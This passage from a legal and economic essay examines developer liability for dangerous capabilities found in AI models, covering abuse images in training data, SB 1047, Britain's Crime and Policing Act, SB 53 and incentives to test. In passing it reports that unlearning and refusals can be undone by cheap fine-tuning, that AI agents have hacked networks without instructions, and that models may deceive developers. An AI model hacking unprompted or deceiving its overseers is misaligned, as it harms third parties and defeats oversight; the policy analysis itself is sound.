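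The models trained on the dataset were harder to deal with. Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024, the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. By then people had been downloading it for almost two years, and the removal did not affect their copies.

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found child sexual abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset that researchers had used since 2019 to teach software to recognize nudity. Mark Russo, an app developer, had uploaded the dataset to Google Drive without knowing what was in it, and Google suspended his accounts. He reported the dataset to the Centre, which got it taken down. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in data it had gathered for AI training.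 Amazon said it removed the images before training and reported them, but the national center that receives such reports said it could do little with them because Amazon had not said where the images came from.

A lawsuit filed in August 2026 raises the question of what a developer should do if it finds out after training. An abuse survivor alleges that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its Grok chatbot on images of her abuse. According to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), she argues in her complaint that deleting individual files doesn't solve the problem while the system can still generate such images. No court has ruled on these allegations, but the argument is sensible, since deleting training files doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

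### Version E: closed models and released weights

In version E, the developer learns of the capability after releasing its model. If the model is closed, it runs on the developer's servers and users only send it requests, so the developer can switch it off for everyone within minutes or restrict it to a few trusted customers while investigating.

Seven days would be far too long to leave such a model running. A public AI service can do harm continuously, whereas a vial of smallpox in a locked freezer is no more dangerous on the seventh day than on the first. After xAI added a one-click image editor to Grok, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok produced 190 sexualized images a minute over 11 days. At that rate, a seven-day grace period would allow about 1.9 million more. The estimate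 includes 23,000 images of children, or one every 41 seconds. xAI later limited image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced access without changing the weights.

A legislature could give the holder a few hours to restrict access, a day or two to report, and several weeks to decide what to do with the weights. An early draft of California's SB 1047 had a 30-day rule for good-faith errors, and newer laws set deadlines for reporting incidents. If hospitals depended on the model, the holder might need more time to restrict access, but that would be a reason to keep the model running only for those hospitals.

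The law would also have to specify when the deadline for acting starts. Suppose a stranger posts a video in which the model appears to break into a power company's network. The developer may need a week to reproduce the attack, and if the deadline runs only from a confirmed result, the developer can delay by testing slowly. The FDA scientists acted on the label, before a laboratory had confirmed that the vials contained smallpox. Similarly, the law could require a developer to restrict the model after a credible report, and make any duty to destroy it depend on confirmation.

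If the developer published the weights, it can do much less. It can warn the users it knows about and ask hosting sites to remove the weights, but it can't make anyone delete a copy. Tangermann (2026), in *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*, links openly available models to a surge in abuse images online. Taking down the original model files would not stop people who already have copies. The most useful step may be to help the likely victims. For example, if the model can exploit a flaw in widely used software, the developer can privately tell the software's maker, who can then issue a fix.

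Under a statute that requires knowledge of the capability, thousands of people who innocently downloaded the weights may become guilty within about a week of reading the developer's warning if they do nothing, while those who never see it stay innocent. The warning is still worth giving, but the statute should give downloaders a clear period in which to delete the model and shouldn't require each of them to file a report.

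The offense in the working case fits these facts badly, because it asks only whether the developer still has the model.

| What the developer does after discovery | Does it still possess the model? | Danger from other people's use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model: withdraws it and locks up the weights | Yes | Small, unless someone steals the weights |
| Closed model: deletes every copy | No | None from this model |
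| Published weights: deletes its own copy | No | Almost unchanged |
| Published weights: keeps a copy to help software makers fix flaws | Yes | Somewhat reduced |

The developer in the third row could escape conviction because it has ended its possession, although it has done almost nothing about the danger. The developers in the first and fourth rows have acted more responsibly and could still go to prison. Under a duty written for AI, a developer's liability should depend on what it does to reduce the danger, so deleting its own copy would count for little if it had already published the weights.

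### Getting rid of a capability without the model

Deleting a model is a drastic remedy if the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and nearly everyone uses it for harmless work. The developer would much rather remove only the dangerous capability, but existing methods often hide a capability without removing it. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues tested a well-known method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. Further training on ten unrelated examples restored most of that knowledge.

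Retraining from scratch without the relevant data is more thorough, but it costs far more and may not work either, since Moonshot's filtered model kept most of its new hacking skill. If a model is dangerous because of its general coding skill, the developer may be unable to remove the danger without making the model much worse at its ordinary tasks. A law that required removal would then amount to a ban on models above a certain level of skill.

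Under the select-agent rules, the government can exempt a weakened strain if a laboratory applies in writing, with scientific evidence, and officials decide that the strain poses no severe threat. If anyone later restores the strain's virulence, the rules apply to it again. A laboratory that claims to have killed a pathogen must confirm this with a test for surviving organisms.

Applied to AI, this approach would let a developer keep its model if safeguards made it harmless enough, provided someone had tried to defeat them as hard as a likely attacker would. A model that refuses to write attack code until someone spends $36 on fine-tuning should fail this test if its weights are public, for much the same reason that courts treated a rifle as a machinegun when its owner could convert it in an afternoon. The same refusals could be adequate on a closed model, because users can't retrain it unless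 the developer lets them, and the developer can add filters and watch for misuse.

The main objection to counting safeguards is that those on the developer's servers, such as filters, do nothing once someone has stolen the weights. The developer would therefore also have to secure the weights, as laboratories must secure their pathogens. Registered laboratories may keep live Ebola virus on those terms, and a legislature could give developers the same option. The developer in version E could then register its closed model and keep it under guard, but this would not excuse weights it had already published, because securing its own servers does not secure the copies that other people have.

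## Statutes and bills that already attach mental states to AI models

The working case uses an invented statute, but legislators have already had to decide what a developer must know before the law holds it responsible for a model. In 2024, California considered making developers swear that their models had no dangerous capabilities. Britain has since created an offense of possessing certain image generators. A bill in the U.S. Senate would make developers criminally liable for hacking by their AI agents if the developers should have known the agents could do it.

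### California's sworn certificate

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the March 20 draft, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or expected to perform about as well as those. The draft defined a "hazardous capability" as an ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. These harms included mass casualties from a weapon and at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

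The definition included abilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model, and it set no limit on the experts' time or budget. A later draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (June 5, 2024), limited the original developer's responsibility for other people's versions. A fine-tuned model stopped counting as a derivative of the original if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training computation. The draft covered only models whose training computation cost more than $100 million, so someone could have spent almost $25 million on fine-tuning, roughly 700,000 times the $36 spent improving Wei and colleagues' hacking agent, and the result would still have counted as a derivative.

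SB 1047 required precautions rather than banning possession. Every developer of a covered model had to take steps such as securing the weights and building a way to shut the model down, unless the developer made a "positive safety determination." To make that determination, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury and explain the basis for its conclusion.

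The June draft let a developer make this determination before training, when it had no model to test, by relying on a comparison with other models. A new model could qualify if it would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, and was no more capable in general. This comparison is reasonable for a model that sorts invoices but less reliable for judging hacking ability, because two models with similar general ability can differ in how well they attack software, as Moonshot's filtered and unfiltered versions did.

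A developer that had not made the determination before training had to test the model afterward. The June draft required the developer's test plan to cover fine-tuning by outside experts trying to demonstrate the dangerous abilities, and to be detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer in version B would have broken this rule unless it had made a valid determination before training.

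The June draft also covered harm that a model causes on its own, counting damage from conduct that would break California's criminal law if a human did it "with the necessary mental state." A court would imagine a person with that mental state, so it would not have to decide whether a model can intend something.

### Thirty days to correct a mistake

The March draft excused a developer that made a good-faith error in its determination if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other rules. A developer that discovered its error on the 31st day would have been too late, however quickly it then acted. The developer in version E, which learns of the capability after release, would usually have missed the deadline. By contrast, a laboratory's seven days for dealing with a dangerous pathogen run from the day it identifies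 the pathogen.

A developer also could not rely on an unreasonable determination, even one made in good faith, so an honest developer that had looked carelessly would have lost its protection. This implies that a reasonable determination would have protected the developer in A even if it turned out to be wrong.

Breaking these rules carried civil penalties. California's attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, and could ask a judge to order the developer to delete the weights. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, these remedies were available only if harm had occurred or there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety, so a developer whose dangerous model sat unused on a secure server might have broken the law without facing a penalty.

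### The argument about jail

Perjury was the exception because it is a crime, punishable in California by up to four years in prison. In the summer of 2024, the startup investor Y Combinator and other opponents argued that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so a developer that made an honest mistake would not be guilty.

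Wiener was right about the developer in version A, which tested its model and believed the result. Version B is less clear because California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement the speaker knows to be false. An executive who swore without qualification that a model had no hacking ability, when nobody had checked, would risk perjury unless she believed it. She could avoid that risk by certifying that the company had run no test and had relied on the model's weak benchmark scores. Prosecutors could then attack her reasoning but would struggle to prove that she lied.

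The executive in C would be at greater legal risk if she knew about the warning signs and left them out of the certificate. In D, the person who signed the statement may have believed it, while the evaluator who knew it was wrong did not sign it. To convict the company, prosecutors would have to combine one employee's statement with another's knowledge, much as the government tried to do in the SAIC fraud case.

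The certificate's earlier standard, to "exclude the possibility" of a capability, was difficult to meet by testing, since even 300 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of about 1%. The June draft instead required "reasonable assurance" that the capability was absent, and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

In August 2024, Wiener accepted amendments that replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones. The amendments also dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, further restricted enforcement before any harm had occurred, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care. Under the final bill, developers no longer had to swear that a model lacked a hazardous capability, but they did have to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

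Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection concerned what a developer should have to know.

### Britain's ban on abuse-image generators

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) resembles the offense in the working case more closely. The section criminalizes possessing, making, adapting or supplying, in England and Wales, a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. A "thing" includes a program or electronic information, so model weights can qualify. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone has used the thing, and the maximum sentence is five years.

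The defenses depend on what the defendant did.

| Charge | Received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time | Did not know, or have cause to suspect, what it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making or adapting | No defense | No defense |
| Possessing | Defense | Defense |
| Supplying or offering to supply | No defense | Defense |

The defendant has to prove either defense, so both are reverse burdens. Someone who downloads a model in good faith can escape conviction by showing that nothing about it should have made them suspicious, but the person who built the model cannot use that defense. Makers can use other defenses, which cover crime prevention and the work of the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

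One explanation for the difference is that makers don't need a defense of ignorance. If "make for use" means that the maker intended that use, someone who didn't know what he was building has not committed the offense. But "for use" could also describe what the thing is suited to do, whatever its maker intended, in which case the maker is strictly liable.

Suppose an engineer trains an image generator on a large dataset that, unknown to him, contains abuse images, and the finished model is good at producing more of them. He is innocent if the offense depends on his purpose, but if it depends on the model's function, he is guilty of making the model and has no defense. A customer who downloads the same model can plead ignorance, and so can the engineer if prosecutors charge him with possessing it rather than making it. His guilt could therefore depend on which charge they choose.

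A prosecutor would point out that Parliament gave this defense to possessors and suppliers but not to makers, which looks deliberate. The engineer's lawyer would rely on the presumption in Sweet's case that a crime requires a mental state. The purpose reading seems better, partly because it avoids convicting the engineer for an innocent mistake that the law excuses in his customers.

Hosting sites get more lenient treatment than either. A site that stores a generator for a user commits no offense if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes it on finding out. Having cause to suspect does not remove this protection. Company directors and managers are personally guilty only if they consented to the company's offense or connived at it, which normally requires that they knew of it. The chief executive in version D would therefore be at much less legal risk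 than John Park was after inspectors found rodents in his warehouse.

According to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, four members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to the bill that would have required providers of online services, including those based on large language models, to assess how likely people were to use the service to create abuse images. Providers regulated under Britain's Online Safety Act would have had two working days to report to Ofcom any risk they identified. Section 72 as enacted contains no such duty.

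Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will come into force on a day that the Secretary of State appoints under section 255. It was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the Act's official text still listed it as prospective.

### Whether a general-purpose model counts

Many image models can produce illegal images if someone removes their safeguards. Whether section 72 covers all of them depends on the phrase "made or adapted for use."

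English courts have interpreted almost the same phrase in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which bans carrying offensive weapons in public. An article is an offensive weapon if it was made or adapted for use in causing injury, or if the carrier intends to use it that way. Courts have held that a flick knife is made for causing injury and that a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it. A kitchen knife is neither, although it can injure someone just as badly, so the prosecution must prove that the carrier intended to injure someone with it.

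On this approach, a general-purpose image model is like the kitchen knife. Someone who fine-tunes it on abuse images adapts it, like the man who breaks the bottle. Section 72 has no equivalent of the rule about the carrier's intentions, so a person who keeps an ordinary model because he plans to make abuse images with it would not be guilty of possessing a generator, though he would break other laws once he made the images.

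The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) on the bill supports this reading. It describes two purposes for testing a model: to find out whether somebody may have made or adapted it for creating prohibited material, and to find out whether people may use it to create such material. These purposes would be the same if every capable model counted as "made or adapted" for that use.

The government's factsheet on the Act, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), goes further and says the offense "will not criminalise AI developers." It says the offense targets people who optimize ordinary models for abuse, for example by training them on the likeness of a particular child, and it mentions a webpage with links to such models for 128 named victims. But a factsheet does not bind a court, and a developer that trained its model for such abuse could still be liable.

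Parliament therefore mostly avoided the problem of the unaware developer by defining the banned item according to its purpose. This works for abuse images because offenders adapt models deliberately, but it would work badly for the dangers in the working case. A ban on models "made or adapted" for hacking might not cover Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not explicitly train it to hack.

### What a reasonable person would think

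Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans making, adapting or supplying a thing, such as software, for use as a generator of fake intimate images of adults. It does not ban possessing one. The maximum sentence is three years. The section came into force on June 29, 2026.

The test is whether a reasonable person, taking account of all the circumstances, would consider that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use, so the prosecution does not have to prove the maker's actual purpose. A developer that sincerely thinks of its product as a fashion app could be guilty if the app's main feature removes clothing from photographs and its advertisements show women before and after.

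The circumstances can also change after release. When a company first releases a general photo editor, few people would say that it is supplying a generator of intimate images. That description starts to seem fair if the company learns that a large share of its users are making such images and keeps the editor unchanged. If the product in version E made intimate images, its developer could therefore begin committing the offense after release without changing the weights.

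A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the thing to make intimate images without consent, a defense similar to due diligence in Canadian law. For a photo editor, the steps might include blocking requests to undress people and checking whether users can get around the block. Makers charged under section 72 have no similar defense, presumably because there is no lawful reason to make that kind of generator outside a few official uses.

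The same Act also contains a more traditional offense, for which the prosecution must prove intention. Under section 77, a person who provides or helps to run an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation can receive up to ten years in prison. Of the Act's offenses for running or building such technology, this one has the longest sentence and the most demanding mental state. Section 77 had also not come into force by late August 2026.

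### Tests that would be crimes

The obvious way for a developer to test whether its model can produce abuse images is to ask it for one, but creating the image is a crime even if the developer deletes it immediately. The Home Office memorandum acknowledges that companies are legally blocked from testing for this capability, or face significant legal risk if they do. They therefore cannot establish whether their safeguards work. The same problem affects tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

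A developer might argue that the existing defense for acts done to prevent crime covers safety testing, but few companies would want to be the first to try that argument in court. In November 2025 the government told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), and it proposed a new defense for them.

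The proposal allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that protect authorized testers. An earlier version had covered only investigations of abuse-image generators. This version also covered extreme pornography and intimate images, and allowed tests of whether people could misuse an ordinary model. The regulations could set conditions, charge testers fees and make it an offense, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations, but the Secretary of State could then authorize individual testers without returning to Parliament.

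According to the factsheet, the Act includes this power, which can allow organizations to possess abuse-image generators in order to test them. The power protects no one until the regulations exist, and then only testers authorized by the Secretary of State. A small developer without authorization would still commit a crime if its test produced abuse images.

This makes it harder to decide whether a developer that didn't test its model had "cause to suspect" what the model was. A court can fairly blame a driver for not opening a parcel he was free to open, but it would be unfair to blame a developer for not running a test that would have been illegal. The developer could still, for example, have checked its training data against databases of known abuse images, or tested separately whether the model produces nudity and whether it produces images of children.

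### Laws that start with a discovery

Most other AI laws require developers to assess or report certain risks rather than regulate possession. Under these laws, the important question is when a developer has learned enough for a deadline to start.

| Law | What starts the deadline | Time allowed | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
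| New York's RAISE Act | Determining that a safety incident has occurred, or having a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model meets the test for "high-impact capabilities," or the provider learns that it will | Two weeks | August 2025 |

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for assessing "catastrophic risk." The term means a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing or using a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. Because the risk must be foreseeable, a capability that nobody could have anticipated falls outside the definition.

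Discovering a dangerous capability does not by itself trigger SB 53's deadline for reporting incidents. Most of the incidents the law lists involve either actual harm, such as a death after someone steals the weights, or a model that dangerously deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. The developer in version E could learn that its released model can attack a power grid and still have no incident to report. The discovery should still affect the risk assessments that the law requires the largest developers to summarize for the state.

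SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The developer in A could rely on this exception if it had told the public that its tests found nothing. If the developer in B announced that its model was safe without having tested it, sincerity alone would not excuse the statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, with no prison time.

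New York's deadline can start earlier than California's, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it. A developer that has seen strong evidence of an incident can't delay its report for a month to confirm every detail.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's two-week deadline to notify the European Commission can start when its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, even if the provider has not noticed. But the Commission can fine the provider only if it broke the rules "intentionally or negligently." The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In practice, providers usually know when the rules apply, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which a developer can count.

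The provider of a model in this category must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any serious risks. The developer in B would break that duty by not testing. The developer in A would probably not be liable if its tests were good enough. A 2023 data protection case against the German property company Deutsche Wohnen is a likely guide for D. The EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a company for a negligent or intentional breach even if its management knew nothing about it.

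### The Hawley–Murphy bill

US senators have proposed a criminal law with an explicit mental state in response to AI agents that hack without instructions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, generally applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without permission. If an AI agent breaks into a network without being asked, prosecutors may be unable to find a person who intended the access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) concludes that existing laws may not provide a clear answer.

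*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make an operator liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

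"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the developer in version B could be guilty of a crime even if no one there had thought about the danger. According to 葉, Murphy said executives could go to prison. A court might therefore require more than ordinary carelessness, as the Model Penal Code does.

The bill's effect on developers would depend on what "capable of hacking" means. Any agent that writes good code can probably exploit a simple flaw, and every large developer knows this. If that ability is enough, the mental-state requirement adds almost nothing, and cases will depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. If the developer must have had reason to know that its agent could carry out the kind of attack that occurred, the developer in A would have a good defense. Justice Ginsburg drew a similar distinction in *Staples* between knowing that a gun is dangerous and knowing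 that it is a machinegun.

The bill differs from a possession offense because it applies to hacking incidents. A developer that kept a capable agent contained would not be liable unless prosecutors could show attempt or conspiracy, both of which normally require intent.

Under the GUARD Act, another bill that Hawley leads, a company's criminal liability could depend on how courts read the word "knowingly." A summary in *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, describes new crimes for companies that "knowingly make available to minors AI companions that solicit or produce sexual content." A company may know that it offers a chatbot to teenagers without knowing that the chatbot will produce such content. If courts followed the U.S. Supreme Court's approach in *X-Citement Video*, they would probably require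 the company to know about the content as well, because the content is what makes the conduct criminal.

### Duty of care in Congress

Congress has also considered a general duty of care that would let injured people sue careless developers. Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed one in 2025 in the AI LEAD Act. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), the bill would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. If someone were hurt and sued, the developer in A would probably win and the developer in B would often lose.

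No such duty had become federal law by October 2026. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) reported in September that members of Congress were still exploring their options and that negotiations were under way. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill the following month to make it easier to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan to address catastrophic risks.

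The White House also favored liability, but through lawsuits under existing law rather than new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Stanciuc adds that experts doubted that current law covers agents acting on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who should pay. Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

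### The five versions under California's draft and section 72

To apply section 72 to the working case, suppose that the undetected capability is producing child sexual abuse images and that the developer trained the model for ordinary illustration. Suppose also that the model is large enough for SB 1047 to apply and that the developer certified it as safe. The table compares the March 2024 draft of SB 1047 with a possession charge under the two readings of section 72.

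| Version | SB 1047, March 2024 draft | Section 72, if "for use" means purpose | Section 72, if "for use" means function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: tested, found nothing | Probably no violation | Not guilty | Not guilty if it proves that it had no cause to suspect |
| B: never tested | Violation unless it could reasonably rule out the capability without a test | Not guilty | Depends on whether it had cause to suspect |
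| C: dropped the follow-up test | Violation, and perjury if the signer knowingly hid the warning signs | Not guilty | Guilty |
| D: one evaluator knew | Probably a violation, but no perjury by a signer who did not know | Not guilty | Depends on whether the evaluator's knowledge counts as the company's |
| E: learned after release | Too late for the 30-day excuse, with new precautions required | Not guilty | Guilty if it keeps the model after discovery |

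If section 72 depends on purpose, the developer is not guilty in any version. Even in E, it can keep the model after learning what the model can do, because the discovery does not change what the developer made it for. If section 72 depends on function, prosecutors could avoid the distinctions in the last column by charging the developer with making the model, and the developer would be guilty in all five versions.

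SB 1047 distinguished between the five versions much better because it accounted for what the developer had reason to believe and how the developer had reached that belief. But it did not specify how long a developer had to act if it discovered a reasonable mistake two months after training.

British law on the images themselves can put those who test a model at greater legal risk than those who don't. The evaluator in D could have seen the capability only by getting the model to produce an illegal image, so unless authorized, that evaluator may be the only person at the company who has committed a crime. The developer in A took a similar risk every time it ran its test, and avoided committing the offence only because the model never produced what the testers asked for. A prosecutor might still call each request an attempt. The developer in B, which never tested the model, has broken no law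 on making images.

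## What each rule does to the incentive to test

A British developer may avoid testing an image model because the test itself could be a crime. Most other tests for dangerous capabilities are lawful, but a developer may still avoid them if a bad result would leave it worse off than not knowing. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly for accidents and consumer products. For each liability rule, they calculate what a company expects to pay if it investigates a danger and if it doesn't, then compare this with the cost to society.

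### A test that costs 10

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) models a company that can find out how dangerous its activity is before deciding how much to spend on precautions. The same reasoning applies to the working case, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has the dangerous capability. If it does and the developer leaves it unguarded, the harm will be $1 billion. Safeguards cost $80 million and prevent all of that harm. A test costs $10 million and, unlike real tests, always gives the right answer.

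If the developer doesn't test, the expected loss to society is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. If it tests, it spends 10 on the test and has a 5% chance of needing the safeguards, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.05 × 80 = 14. Testing therefore saves 36. Installing the safeguards without testing would cost 80, which is worse than doing nothing, because the model is probably harmless.

Under strict liability for harm, the developer's own costs are the same as society's, so it tests. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports Shavell's general result that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. The right amount is sometimes none, but in the example the developer would pay up to 46 for the test, which is also the most society should want it to spend.

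Under the knowing-possession rule, the developer is liable only if it knew about the capability. If it doesn't test, it pays nothing, even if the capability harms others. If it tests, it expects to pay 14, because after a bad result it must buy safeguards or face a bill for 1,000. So it doesn't test. It wouldn't run even a free test, because it would still expect to spend 4 on safeguards. Treating willful blindness as knowledge doesn't change this, because willful blindness requires a high probability that the capability exists, and 5% is far too low.

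A recklessness rule does better, since a court might well find the 5% risk unjustifiable when a test would save society 36. But the rule covers only risks that someone at the developer has considered, so it gives a cynical company a reason to discourage its staff from listing the dangers they should test for.

### Which kind of negligence

The effect of a negligence rule on testing depends on whether reasonable care includes finding out about the risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle compare several versions of the rule. Under the one they call "actual information" negligence, a court judges a company's precautions by what the company knew. The developer that didn't test knew only that the expected harm was 50, and the safeguards cost 80, so leaving them out was reasonable. The developer therefore pays nothing and has no more reason to test than under the knowledge rule.

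Under what Shavell calls "complete" negligence, a company that fails to inform itself is negligent regardless of its other precautions. The developer then expects to pay 50 if it doesn't test, so it tests. A court could get the same result by requiring the precautions that an informed company would have taken. A developer that had neither tested nor added safeguards would then be negligent whenever its model turned out to have the capability.

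Even the actual-information rule can encourage testing if precautions are cheap. If the safeguards cost 30, an untested developer would have to install them, because 30 is less than the expected harm of 50. Testing first, and installing safeguards only if the test showed they were needed, would cost an average of 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11.5. A legislature could create the same incentive even when safeguards cost 80 by requiring them on every untested model, roughly as the early drafts of California's SB 1047 did.

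Negligence can also lead companies to test too much, a result Bajtelsmit and Thistle credit to a 1992 paper by Kaplow and Shavell. Suppose 100 of harm remains even with the safeguards, and the test costs 43. Testing then costs society 43 + 0.05 × (80 + 100) = 52, slightly more than the expected loss of 50 without the test. But a developer that tests and installs the safeguards has taken due care and doesn't pay for the remaining harm. Its own expected cost is 47, so it tests anyway. When the danger is mass harm, too much testing seems a much smaller worry than too little.

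### A penalty for possession

The statute in the working case punishes possession before anyone is hurt. Suppose liability is strict, the penalty is 200, and outsiders have a 20% chance of finding the capability if it exists. A developer that doesn't test expects to pay 0.05 × 0.2 × 200 = 2.

A bad test result goes into the developer's records. Suppose the authorities are then certain to learn of it. Testing costs 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 20, before any spending on safeguards. Ignorance is no defense under this rule, but it makes a conviction less likely. A bigger penalty widens the gap between the cost of testing and the cost of not testing. With a penalty of 1,000, testing costs 60 and not testing costs 10.

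A safe harbor on discovery, which spares a developer that reports the capability and installs safeguards, reduces the cost of testing to 14. Not testing still costs only 2. For a penalty *P* to make testing worthwhile,

0.05 × 0.2 × *P* > 14, so *P* > 1,400.

That is seven times the original penalty and more than the harm itself. It has to be this large because a developer who doesn't test escapes the penalty 99% of the time. The model is harmless in 95% of cases, and in another 4% nobody finds the capability. If outsiders found every dangerous model, a penalty above 280 would be enough. Rarer dangers require even larger penalties. With a 2% chance of the capability, testing would still be worthwhile for society, at an expected cost of 11.6 against 20, but the penalty would have to exceed 2,900.

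| Rule | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Does the developer test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability for harm | 50 | 14 | Yes |
| Liability for harm only with knowledge | 0 | 14 | No |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | 0 | 14 | No |
| Negligence, including failure to test | 50 | 14 | Yes |
| Strict possession, penalty 200, no safe harbor | 2 | 20 plus any safeguards | No |
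| Strict possession, penalty 200, safe harbor | 2 | 14 | No |
| Strict possession, penalty 1,500, safe harbor | 15 | 14 | Yes |

### When companies must disclose what they find

A safe harbor usually requires the developer to report what it found, and having to report bad results can discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how risky their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, they announce good results and withhold bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company got a bad result or never tested.

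Suppose the chance of the capability is still 5%, and a developer earns 100 if customers know that its model lacks the capability and 20 if they know that the model has it. Under mandatory disclosure, customers take silence to mean only that the developer hasn't tested, and a silent developer earns 94. Under voluntary disclosure, they also suspect that it tested and withheld a bad result, so it earns 88.

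| | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected profit after testing | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 88 = 99.4 | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96 |
| Profit without testing | 88 | 94 |
| Most the developer would pay for a test | 11.4 | 2 |

A test that costs 10 is therefore worth running only if the developer is allowed to hide a bad result. Mandatory disclosure removes most of the reason to test in this example, but not all of it, since the information is still worth 2.

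Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure informs customers of companies' unfavorable test results, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to test more and so produces more favorable results. Either rule can also be better under negligence, because in their model companies take due care and never have to pay damages. Under strict liability the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because customers expect full compensation and don't mind how risky the product is.

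The model fits AI imperfectly because the people harmed in it are customers. A hospital that uses an AI system to summarize patient records may not much care whether the system could help someone attack a power grid. The possible victims are strangers who can't protect themselves by buying something else. Disclosure may therefore be more valuable, because it lets governments and grid operators prepare. But the developer may also be more reluctant to test if it expects a regulator to restrict the system.

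### Evidence that companies choose not to know

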